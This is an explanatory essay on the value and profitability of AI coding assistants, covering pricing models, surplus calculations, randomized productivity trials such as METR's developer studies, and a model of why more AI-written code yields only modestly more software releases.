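# Who gains from AI coding assistants: the value to users, the cost of serving them and the profits of their makers

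## What does it mean to measure the value and the profit of a coding assistant?

An AI coding assistant is a product that helps people write software using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code. The first to reach a wide public, GitHub Copilot, appeared in June 2022 and finished lines of code as a developer typed them. Newer products carry out whole programming tasks from a written request. Companies sell coding assistants for tens to thousands of dollars per developer per month. People disagree about how much the assistants are worth to the individuals and firms that use them, and about whether the sellers earn enough to cover the cost of running and developing the models. The answers depend partly on how value and profit are defined, because time saved is not the same as value gained, and a company can profit from one customer while losing money overall.

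### Products and prices

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort coding assistants by how closely the developer supervises them. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. A synchronous agent reads the project's files, edits several of them, runs tests and revises its own work while the developer watches and approves. Examples are Cursor, a code editor, and Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. An asynchronous agent is given a bug to fix or a feature to build, works on it alone and returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before they enter the project. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so in practice the two kinds of agent differ in the size of the task and the amount of supervision.

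These uses require very different amounts of computing. Models read and write text in tokens, units a few characters long, and each token requires the provider to do some inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests (as opposed to training it). Completing a line takes few tokens, but an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a long session can use a great many, even with prompt caching. Caching stores text the model has already processed so that reading it again takes much less computing.

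Sellers charge for coding assistants in three ways. With per-seat pricing, an employer pays a fixed amount for each developer who has access. GitHub (2026) charges $19 or $39 per user per month on its two business plans. With a flat-rate subscription, one person pays a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a guide updated in December 2026, lists individual Claude plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. Anthropic's weekly limits on these plans are in the ratio 1 to 5 to 10, so a dollar buys about the same weekly allowance on each. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* also lists flat-rate subscriptions, including a plan from $100 a month that allows 5 or 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan.

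Under usage-based billing, customers pay per token, often by calling a model directly through an API. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic reports that companies spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code, or $150 to $250 per developer a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 per active day.

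Many contracts now mix these forms. Since June 2026 a GitHub seat has included credits equal to its price, which agents and chat use up token by token, while autocomplete remains unmetered. In April, OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) announced seats with no fixed fee, but OpenAI closed them to new Business customers in June. Sellers are moving towards metering because the computing cost of requests varies so widely. GitHub explained that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. Cursor (2025) similarly objected that a fixed price per request overcharges for simple questions and undercharges for hard ones.

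### One customer in numbers

A hypothetical firm with ten developers would pay up to $10,000 a month rather than go without a coding assistant. That maximum is its willingness to pay (WTP). The provider charges $200 a month per developer, or $2,000 in total. Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it, so the firm's is $8,000 a month.

Now suppose the firm already subscribes and someone offers it money to go without the assistant for a month. The least it would take is its willingness to accept (WTA). It would lose $10,000 of benefit but save $2,000, so $8,000 would leave it no worse off. WTA for a good that one is still paying for therefore equals consumer surplus, which is already net of the price, so subtracting the price again would be a mistake. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which values AI tools in general for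 American users, uses this equality. If the firm had paid for the month in advance and could get no refund, its WTA would be the full $10,000.

The provider spends $800 a month on computing to serve the ten developers. Its producer surplus, the amount it receives minus the extra cost of supplying the assistant, is $1,200. Together the firm and the provider gain $9,200, of which the firm keeps 87%. A higher price would change the division but not the total, as long as the firm kept using the assistant just as much. At $500 per developer, the firm would keep $5,000 and the provider $4,200.

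Company accounts use related but different terms. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here $1,200 out of $2,000, or 60%. It is usually close to producer surplus as a share of revenue, but the two can differ, for instance when the provider books the cost of machines that would otherwise be idle. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research and the training of new models.

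Suppose the provider has 1,000 customers like this firm. It takes in $2 million a month and spends $0.8 million on serving them, which leaves a gross profit of $1.2 million. It also spends $1.5 million on research, training, sales and administration, so it makes an operating loss of $0.3 million, an operating margin of minus 15%. Its unit economics (revenue and cost for a single customer) are still good, because each customer brings in more than it costs to serve. Another 250 such customers would bring the provider to break-even, but only if its other spending stayed at $1.5 million. A provider whose customers would leave for a better model has to keep training new models, and if that spending grows as fast as gross profit, adding customers won't eliminate the loss. Many providers also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years, and they owe that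 money whether or not the customers arrive.

Real accounts seldom separate these costs so clearly. The research firm Sacra calculated that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, yet the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of that year. The ratio does not give a gross margin, because that spending covers more than serving customers.

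A company can also lose money on some customers and profit from the plan as a whole. If a subscriber pays $200 and uses computing that costs the company $500, lighter users may cover the $300 loss. One heavy user's token count is therefore poor evidence of whether a flat-rate plan is profitable.

### Who uses, who pays and who gains

The buyer of a coding assistant is usually an employer, not a household. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes a contract in which the seat fee buys only access. The organisation pays separately for every token, and its administrators can cap spending for the whole company and for each person. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that business products, including those unrelated to coding, bring in around 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Consumer surplus from coding assistants is therefore mostly the surplus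 of firms: the profit that the assistant adds, minus the bill for it.

The firm may not keep that gain. If its developers finish early and go home, they enjoy part of the benefit themselves, and the firm will be willing to pay less for a tool whose effects it does not see. If they bargain for higher pay, the gain goes into wages. If the firm's rivals buy the same assistant, competition may push down the price of software, passing the gain to whoever buys it. This makes it easy to count the same gain twice. If the invented firm cut its prices by $3,000 a month because of this competition, it would keep $5,000 of its $8,000 and its existing customers would get the other $3,000, but the total would still be $8,000. The user and the payer are the same person only when a self-employed developer has a personal subscription, and even then competition can pass some of the gain to clients.

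The measured value of a coding assistant can therefore depend on who is asked. A developer might give up very little salary to keep a tool that saves the employer a great deal, but more to keep one that only makes the day more pleasant. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised this objection to its own survey of technical workers, saying that what employees would personally give up to keep AI is a flawed measure because employers capture its value at work.

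### Hours saved and value created

Most evidence on what a firm gains is measured in time. Suppose the assistant cuts one kind of task, such as building an internal dashboard, from ten hours to two. The invented firm's developers used to build ten dashboards a month, which took 100 hours. Now they build 50 in the same 100 hours. Suppose also that an hour of a developer's time is worth $100 in other work.

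The firm would have built ten of the dashboards anyway. Each now takes eight hours less, which saves 80 hours, or $8,000. The firm could have stopped at ten and put the free time into other work, but it chose to build more, presumably because that was better still. So the true gain is at least 80 hours.

Counting eight hours for all 50 dashboards gives an upper bound of 400 hours, or $40,000. The true value is lower, because the firm could always have spent ten hours on one of the 40 additional dashboards and chose not to, so each must be worth less than ten hours to it. Each must also be worth at least two hours, or the developers would not build it now. Subtracting the two hours of work leaves between zero and eight hours of value for each additional dashboard.

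Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the general version. Write t₀ and t₁ for the time a task takes before and after AI, and x₀ and x₁ for the number of tasks done before and after. If time always has the same value in its other uses, then

(t₀ − t₁) × x₀ ≤ gain in value ≤ (t₀ − t₁) × x₁.

The exact gain is the area under the demand curve between t₁ and t₀. The demand curve here records how many dashboards the firm would want at each cost in hours, with time playing the part that money plays in a shop. Knowing the two end points does not fix the curve between them, and the invented firm's record of ten dashboards before and 50 after fits any of these cases:

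| What the forty additional dashboards are worth | Gain in hours | Gain at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours each, just the time they take | 80 | $8,000 |
| Two and a half hours each | 100 | $10,000 |
| Values that follow a demand curve of constant elasticity | 161 | $16,100 |
| Values spread evenly between two and ten hours | 240 | $24,000 |
| Almost ten hours each | 400 | $40,000 |

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. In the middle row, each one percent fall in the time a dashboard takes raises the number of dashboards by about one percent, so the total time spent on them stays at 100 hours. The gain is then 100 × ln(10/2), or 161 hours. Macroeconomists often use this shortcut, which they call Hulten's theorem, but it rests on an assumption about demand and can overstate or understate the gain.

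A firm that would pay at most $10,000 a month for the assistant belongs in the second row. Its additional dashboards are useful, but only just worth making. A seller who multiplied eight hours by 50 dashboards would calculate the firm's monthly surplus as $38,000 after the $2,000 bill, but the actual surplus is $8,000.

In a companion note, METR (2026) works with ratios instead of hours. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes eight a day instead of four, and still writes four documents. The engineer is 33% more productive on the old mix of work and 50% more productive on the new mix. These two figures are bounds on the true gain, which is 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. The bounds are fairly tight because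 AI changed the time the work takes only moderately. In another METR example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The bounds are then 67% and 200%, and the gain in value is 124%.

The gap can be even wider for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them so much quicker. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began to build personal apps once a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, yet they judge the gain in value to be modest. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that he didn't want them much relative to the work they required.

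Records of what people did with a coding agent are a selective sample of the new mix of tasks, because people use the agent where they expect it to help. METR (2026) estimated time savings from such transcripts. It therefore called the result a "soft upper bound" and warned that a tenfold time saving on those tasks does not mean ten times the value.

Counting code can also overstate the gain in output, because writing code is only part of the job. METR (2026) considered AI researchers who had spent half their time on coding and whose output of code then rose eightfold. Under a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies together the inputs, each raised to a fixed power, their total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66, and it could be lower still if the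 new code is wordier than the old.

The two bounds hold only for a worker who knows which tasks AI speeds up and divides their time to get the most value. METR lists several ways real workers depart from this. They act on the speed-up they perceive, which may differ from the real one, and they may spend time on a tool today to be good at it next year. There is also no natural way to split a working day into tasks. Such departures can be large enough to reverse the order of the bounds.

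Employment complicates this, because the developer often picks the task while the employer pays for the time. Suppose the forty additional dashboards please the developers who build them but are worth nothing to the firm. Building them takes 80 hours, exactly the time the assistant saved on the first ten, so the firm gains nothing and still has to pay for the assistant.

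## Do coding assistants make developers faster?

The bounds on a firm's gain depend first on how long a task takes with a coding assistant and how long it takes without one. Researchers can observe only one of these times for any given task. Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't is a poor substitute, because those who choose a new tool may already be faster. Researchers therefore choose at random who gets the assistant, or which tasks may use it, and compare the averages. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a speed-up of nearly two times, partly because the tools changed so much between 2022 and 2026 and partly because the experiments compared different things.

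### Autocomplete, 2022 to 2023

The largest field experiments tested autocomplete, the oldest kind of assistant. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot that employers ran themselves to decide whether to adopt it. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture did the same with 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023 and added a training session. An anonymous electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order in the autumn of 2023, so some teams had Copilot six weeks before others.

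Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. By then the control group had heard of such tools and wanted them, so Microsoft ended the trial early. To estimate the effect on people who actually used Copilot, Cui and colleagues treated the random offer as an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, this method divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share of people using the tool. If an offer raised use by 40 percentage points and output by 10%, the effect on a user would be 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%. The method works only if the offer affects output solely through use of the tool.

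By this method, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about 6% to 46%. The interval is wide despite the large number of developers because most completed no pull request in a typical week. At Accenture, only 13% of developer-weeks contained one. Less experienced developers gained more. The later journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that the results varied across the three firms, so the 26% averages noisy and unequal effects.

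A count of pull requests is also an indirect measure of speed, because an assistant may lead people to split the same work into smaller pull requests, which raises the count without saving time. Cui and colleagues argue that a firm's own conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task, but the tasks tend to be artificial. In one of the best-known experiments, developers with AI took 56% less time to write a very basic web server. That task is unlike most programming work and is probably close to many examples in the model's training data.

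### Experienced developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raise both objections in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and they designed a trial to address them. The researchers, who worked at METR, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

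Each developer first listed real bugs to fix and features to build, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether AI was allowed. Because the tasks were listed before the toss, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting work into smaller tasks afterwards. Randomising by task also meant that each of the 16 developers worked under both conditions, which makes the small sample more informative than if each had worked under only one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools or none, but they mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of the time.

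The quantity of interest was the proportional change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers reported their own times, including time spent on corrections after review. Becker and colleagues used the earlier forecasts to adjust for task difficulty, in case random assignment had put more of the hard tasks in one group.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

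Since the developers could have chosen not to use the AI, they must either have misjudged when it would help or have preferred easier work to faster work. Their answers afterwards suggest that misjudgment was at least part of the reason. This is a reason for caution about any figure based on developers' own impressions, including the median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work that 349 technical workers reported to METR in 2026.

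To explain the result, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes, including the size of the projects, their strict quality standards and the developers' inexperience with the tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). They found evidence for five causes and against six, and could not settle the other ten. They also warned against generalising from the trial. The developers knew their code unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and the tools date from early 2025. The trial's measurement of speed is now mainly of historical interest, but the trial is still the clearest evidence that developers can be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down.

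### A trial that developers did not want to join

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and gave reasons not to trust them. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (where projects' code is stored), some of them newer and smaller than those in the first trial. Each task was again randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

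When AI was allowed, returning developers took 18% less time per task (interval −38% to +9%) and new developers took 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented the first result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The people who wrote them used a result from ten developers, left out its interval and ignored the researchers' own verdict that the data were unreliable. They also confused time per task with tasks per hour, since someone who needs 18% less time for each task completes 22% more tasks in an hour.

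The change from +19% to −18% also can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the second figure covers only 10 of the original 16 developers, and they had had months to practise.

The larger problem was selection. Participants had to accept that they could not use AI on about half of their tasks, chosen at random, and by late 2025 a growing share of developers refused. Suppose that AI saves 70 out of 100 developers 10% of their time and saves the other 30 developers 50%. If all of them have the same workload, the average saving is 22%. If the 30 who gain most stay away, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining 70 would measure a saving of only 10%. METR (2026) thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for refusing, although the cut in pay probably contributed. Developers who stay away because of the pay may have average gains, in which case their absence would not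 bias the result in either direction.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and explained: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take ten hours by hand and two with AI. All ten tasks take 36 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a saving of 49%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial records a saving of 10%, which understates the time AI saves across the whole list. However, 49% would overstate the gain in value if the two long tasks were "Cadillac tasks".

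Some developers submitted a task, learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and then didn't finish it. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the no-AI tasks that get finished are shorter on average than those assigned. For example, if two no-AI tasks would take one hour and nine hours, dropping the longer one lowers the average from five hours to one. This would make working without AI look quicker than it is, and so would also hide a gain from AI.

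Recorded task times become less reliable when a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs. If both tasks are finished after 75 minutes but the developer records an hour for each, the total comes to two hours, and AI looks slower than it was. AI can also look faster than it was. If AI is forbidden on the second task, stopping repeatedly to check on the agent may lengthen the time recorded for working without AI. METR says only that developers found it hard to report their time in these conditions. Double counting seems the more likely error, but nobody has shown which had the larger effect.

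Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If AI led them to write more, the extra work would count against it, even though any time they saved by writing careless code would count in its favor.

METR concluded that refusal and withheld tasks probably make its estimates a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that developers in early 2026 were likely to be gaining more from AI than a year before. It called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The estimates are a lower bound only in the sense that the known biases mostly push them down. With samples this small, chance could have pushed them up by as much or more. The selection also affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so it would be wrong to assume that the −4% estimate conceals an enormous speed-up.

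### Comparing two models instead

If developers refuse to work without AI, a study can compare developers using different AI models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible.

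People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times.

The design avoids several faults of the previous trial. Both groups use AI, so developers who are unwilling to work without it have no reason to stay out. There is only one task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. The study counts only the person's active time, so an agent that runs while its user is away doesn't distort the measurement. The factor of 1.8 therefore applies to developers' active time, and the work isn't necessarily finished 1.8 times sooner.

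The pilot cannot measure the effect of having AI at all. The total gain from Fable 5 would be larger than 1.8 times if people with Opus 4.6 already worked faster than people without AI, and smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed them down. The result also depends on the task. An agent can measure a script's running time after each change, so it can try one idea after another with little supervision, but much ordinary programming has no such score. Improvements also tend to get smaller as this kind of work goes on. When the last few hours add little, a model that is only somewhat better can reach the same point in far less time, so the ratio of hours exaggerates the difference in the finished product.

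A natural experiment with the same newer model found no comparable jump in everyday work. In June 2026, a US export control directive took Fable 5 away from all its users for 19 days, and most of them switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users through the suspension and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who had never used it. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. However, that share had little room to rise, because over 90% of pull requests were already being merged. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had merged 95% themselves.

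Pull requests merged per week are a better measure of pace in Hua's study, but she could compare them only for developers who moved between other Claude models in 2026. Those who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. An 80% jump in output is far outside that range. The two findings can both be right, because the upgrades were different and Opus 4.8 was a stronger substitute for Fable 5 than Opus 4.6 would have been. A week is also a short time to learn a new model. Developers may also have used a better model to attempt harder work or to finish earlier, and a count of pull requests misses both. Still, a speed-up on one well-chosen task does not predict how much more a developer will produce.

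### Social scientists with Claude Code

Another trial studied people who, unlike programmers, write code as only one part of their job. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. From March 2026, the researchers gave 400 of them access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), the control group had 560 members, and the 400 received two months of a Claude Max subscription, worth about $200. About four in five people in each group answered the final survey.

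The treated group started 14% more empirical projects and submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers. The interval for papers ran from −6.4% to +14.5%, so the trial did not detect an increase in finished work. Automated grading showed no clear difference in quality either. Six months is short for academic research, so some of the additional projects may still become papers. The interval also includes a gain in papers as large as the gain in projects.

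*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean news report (송, 2026), gives more detail on why the additional projects had not led to more papers. Among researchers who did not use coding agents, 56% named getting hold of data as at least a moderate constraint on their work and 49% named writing, but only 34% named cleaning data and coding. In the treated group, 55% said that coding had become quicker or easier, while 6% said that they had more time to think or write. Claude Code was speeding up a step that was not the main obstacle for most of these researchers. In an exploratory analysis that fits this explanation, treated researchers who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial produced 23.6% more papers. But the team had not registered that analysis in advance, and a search through many subgroups can produce such a figure by chance.

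The trial measures the effect of offering a tool, as the Copilot experiments did before Cui and colleagues adjusted their results for actual use. After six months, 46% of the treated group regularly used a coding agent, compared with 27% of the control group. The averages therefore include many people for whom the offer changed little, so the effect on those who took it up is probably larger than 14%.

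Anthropic's close involvement in the study matters because it sells the tool. MIT's business school paid for the research, but Anthropic supplied the subscriptions and published the study. One of its three authors, Maxim Massenkoff, works at Anthropic, and another, Nathan Wilmers, took a paid position there while the study was under way. The grader was an Anthropic model. But the researchers chose their outcomes in advance, which limits the scope for picking flattering ones, and they published a disappointing result on papers. The count of new projects deserves more suspicion, because participants knew they had received a free tool and reported their own activity. It is also easier to start a project, or to claim to have started one, than to submit a paper.

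The same study also followed 248 researchers who were using coding agents before it began and so were not randomised. They posted or submitted 27% more papers than the control group, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Some of that gap may be a real benefit of longer and broader use, but the paper interprets it as a sign that productive researchers adopt new tools early. A vendor who compared customers with everyone else would have advertised the whole 27% as a benefit of its product.

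### Speed in late 2026

Results from the experiments that measured pace can all be expressed as tasks completed per hour relative to the comparison group. For the Copilot trials, this assumes that working hours stayed the same.

| Experiment | Compared with | Reported result | Relative pace (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, autocomplete, 2022–2023 | No Copilot | 26% more pull requests | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |
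| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | No AI | 19% more time | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | No AI | 18% less time | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | No AI | 4% less time | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| METR, November 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 | 1.8 |

The rows do not form a trend, because the people, tasks and comparisons differ between them. None compares the agents of late 2026 with working by hand. Current coding agents probably make experienced developers faster on average. The late-2025 estimates lean toward a speedup even though their biases mostly understate AI's benefit, and the models have improved since. The gain can be large on tasks where an agent can check its own progress, but its average size across all of a developer's work is unknown.

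A better experiment would narrow the range, but no single percentage would hold for everyone. Someone who knows a codebase thoroughly gains less from help than someone new to it. The answer also depends on whether one counts the tasks that people did before AI or those they choose now, as the dashboards showed, and on whose time is counted. Suppose a developer needs three hours for a task, while an agent finishes it in two hours and needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The task is finished 1.5 times as fast, but the developer spends only one ninth as much time on it. A team waiting for an urgent repair cares about how soon the task is finished, while a firm short of developers cares about how much of their time it takes.

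Researchers have not agreed on how to measure productivity either. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They conclude that coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not justify a simple claim that holds in every setting.

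For a buyer, the remaining uncertainty is large compared with the price. The invented firm from earlier pays $200 a month per developer and values an hour at $100. If each developer programs for 100 hours a month, a 4% time saving is worth $400 and leaves the firm $200 a month ahead per developer. At the favourable end of the same estimate, a 15% saving leaves it $1,300 ahead. At the other end, tasks take 9% longer and the firm loses $1,100, including the subscription.

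## Does more code become more finished software?

Most of the experiments so far timed developers at their tasks or counted their pull requests. A firm earns nothing from a pull request until it becomes part of software that somebody uses, and people must complete several more steps first. If those steps take as long as before, a developer who writes code twice as fast may deliver only a little more software. Two large studies, one mainly of public projects and the other inside firms, followed the work through these later steps and found that much of the gain in code did not lead to more finished software.

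### From a line of code to a customer

Developers write lines of code and keep them in files. When they finish a small piece of work, they save the related changes as a commit, with a short description, so that they can undo the whole set later. One or more commits go into a pull request, which a reviewer reads and either approves or sends back for corrections. Once it is approved, a developer merges it into the project. Every so often the developers package the project's code as a release, a numbered version that people can install. Customers still have to find the release, install it and keep using it.

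A release can contain hundreds of commits, so the raw counts get smaller at each step from lines of code to releases, and percentage changes are easier to compare. If every step grew by the same percentage, doubling the lines of code would double the releases.

### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured each of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest host of software projects. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot.

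Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so their output would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They used the matched developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who show no public sign of using AI may be using it privately. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the matched developers.

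| Step | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone | Cumulative, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The cumulative figures are sums of the other columns, which describe different people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so nobody observed one group of developers going from no AI to 180% more commits. "Projects" means the number of repositories a developer worked on in a week, so the 50% figure does not measure completed projects.

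The percentages are also averages over individuals, so a person who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. If the first goes from one commit to two and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained most from supervised agents (217% more commits) and the most active quarter gained least (62%), so a whole firm's output would probably rise by less than the table suggests.

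The gain in releases also differs between products. Claude Code users made 29% more releases. Codex users made 94% more commits under their own names, but their releases rose by 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The products attract different kinds of developer, and the data cannot separate the tool's effect from differences between the developers who chose it.

Demirer and colleagues used app store data to see whether the extra software reached users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. Yet the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone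 apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

The store data show that the many new apps have not found a large audience, either because the apps are poor or because people have limited attention for new ones. But the researchers go too far when they conclude that the data rule out the main ways the additional apps could have benefited consumers. They counted only new apps, so they would miss an old app that its developers improved with AI, and most people spend their time in apps they already have. Ratings and downloads are also a rough guide to value, as the researchers acknowledge. An app that saves 50 accountants an hour a day would look like a failure by these measures.

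### Why unlimited code gives a limited gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking percentages with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. Reviewing a pull request, for example, takes both the code and somebody's attention. The model depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

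Suppose AI multiplies the output of one step by A while human effort at the next step stays the same. Output at the next step is then multiplied by

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the step's output depends on the work coming in from the step before. With θ = 0.75, a 1% increase in incoming work raises output by about 0.75%, though this ratio holds only for small changes. The researchers fitted the values to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, and people do everything after that. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

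If the supply of code were unlimited, A^(−3) would fall to zero and the formula would reduce to 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Infinitely many lines would yield only 59% more finished files, because people would still have to assemble and check the code. Using 1.59 as the input to the next step gives [0.75 × 1.59^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.32, so commits would rise by 32%. Repeating the calculation gives the last column of this table.

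| Step | Observed with autocomplete | Model, code doubles | Model, code rises 228% | Model, unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +50.8% | +42.8% | +54.5% | +58.7% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +25.3% | +30.2% | +31.7% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +16.6% | +19.2% | +20.0% |
| Projects | +13.6% | +11.4% | +13.0% | +13.5% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +8.1% | +9.1% | +9.5% |

Doubling the amount of code would raise releases by 8.1%, while unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5%. Code beyond the first doubling adds little because people still have to do the other work needed for a release.

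Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, well above the limit for a tool that only writes lines of code. This is consistent with the model because agents also help with commits and pull requests. If pull requests became unlimited, only two steps would remain, and releases would rise by 32%. A tool that helps a little with the late steps can raise releases more than one that helps enormously with the early steps.

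The size of these limits is much less certain than their existence. The researchers fitted two numbers to five data points and assumed that every step works the same way, and they call the exercise suggestive. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code would raise releases by 31%. At 0.75 it would raise them by 125%, and at 1 or above there would be no limit.

The calculation also holds human effort fixed at every later step, although developers who no longer write code have time for other work. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a developer's time, and the developer now divides that time among the later steps in proportion to the time each already takes. Effort at those steps rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and releases rise by a factor of 1.43 × 1.095, or 1.57. This 57% gain is six times as large as before, but still finite. How much firms gain from AI-written code depends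 heavily on whether they can move people to the remaining work.

### Inside firms

Public projects are a poor guide to how firms reorganise work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software lets employers analyse their engineering teams' activity. The paper's August version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data include code, calendars and records from Jira, where teams list tasks as "issues" and mark them resolved. A team resolves an issue once the code is in use, so resolved issues are closer to finished work than commits are.

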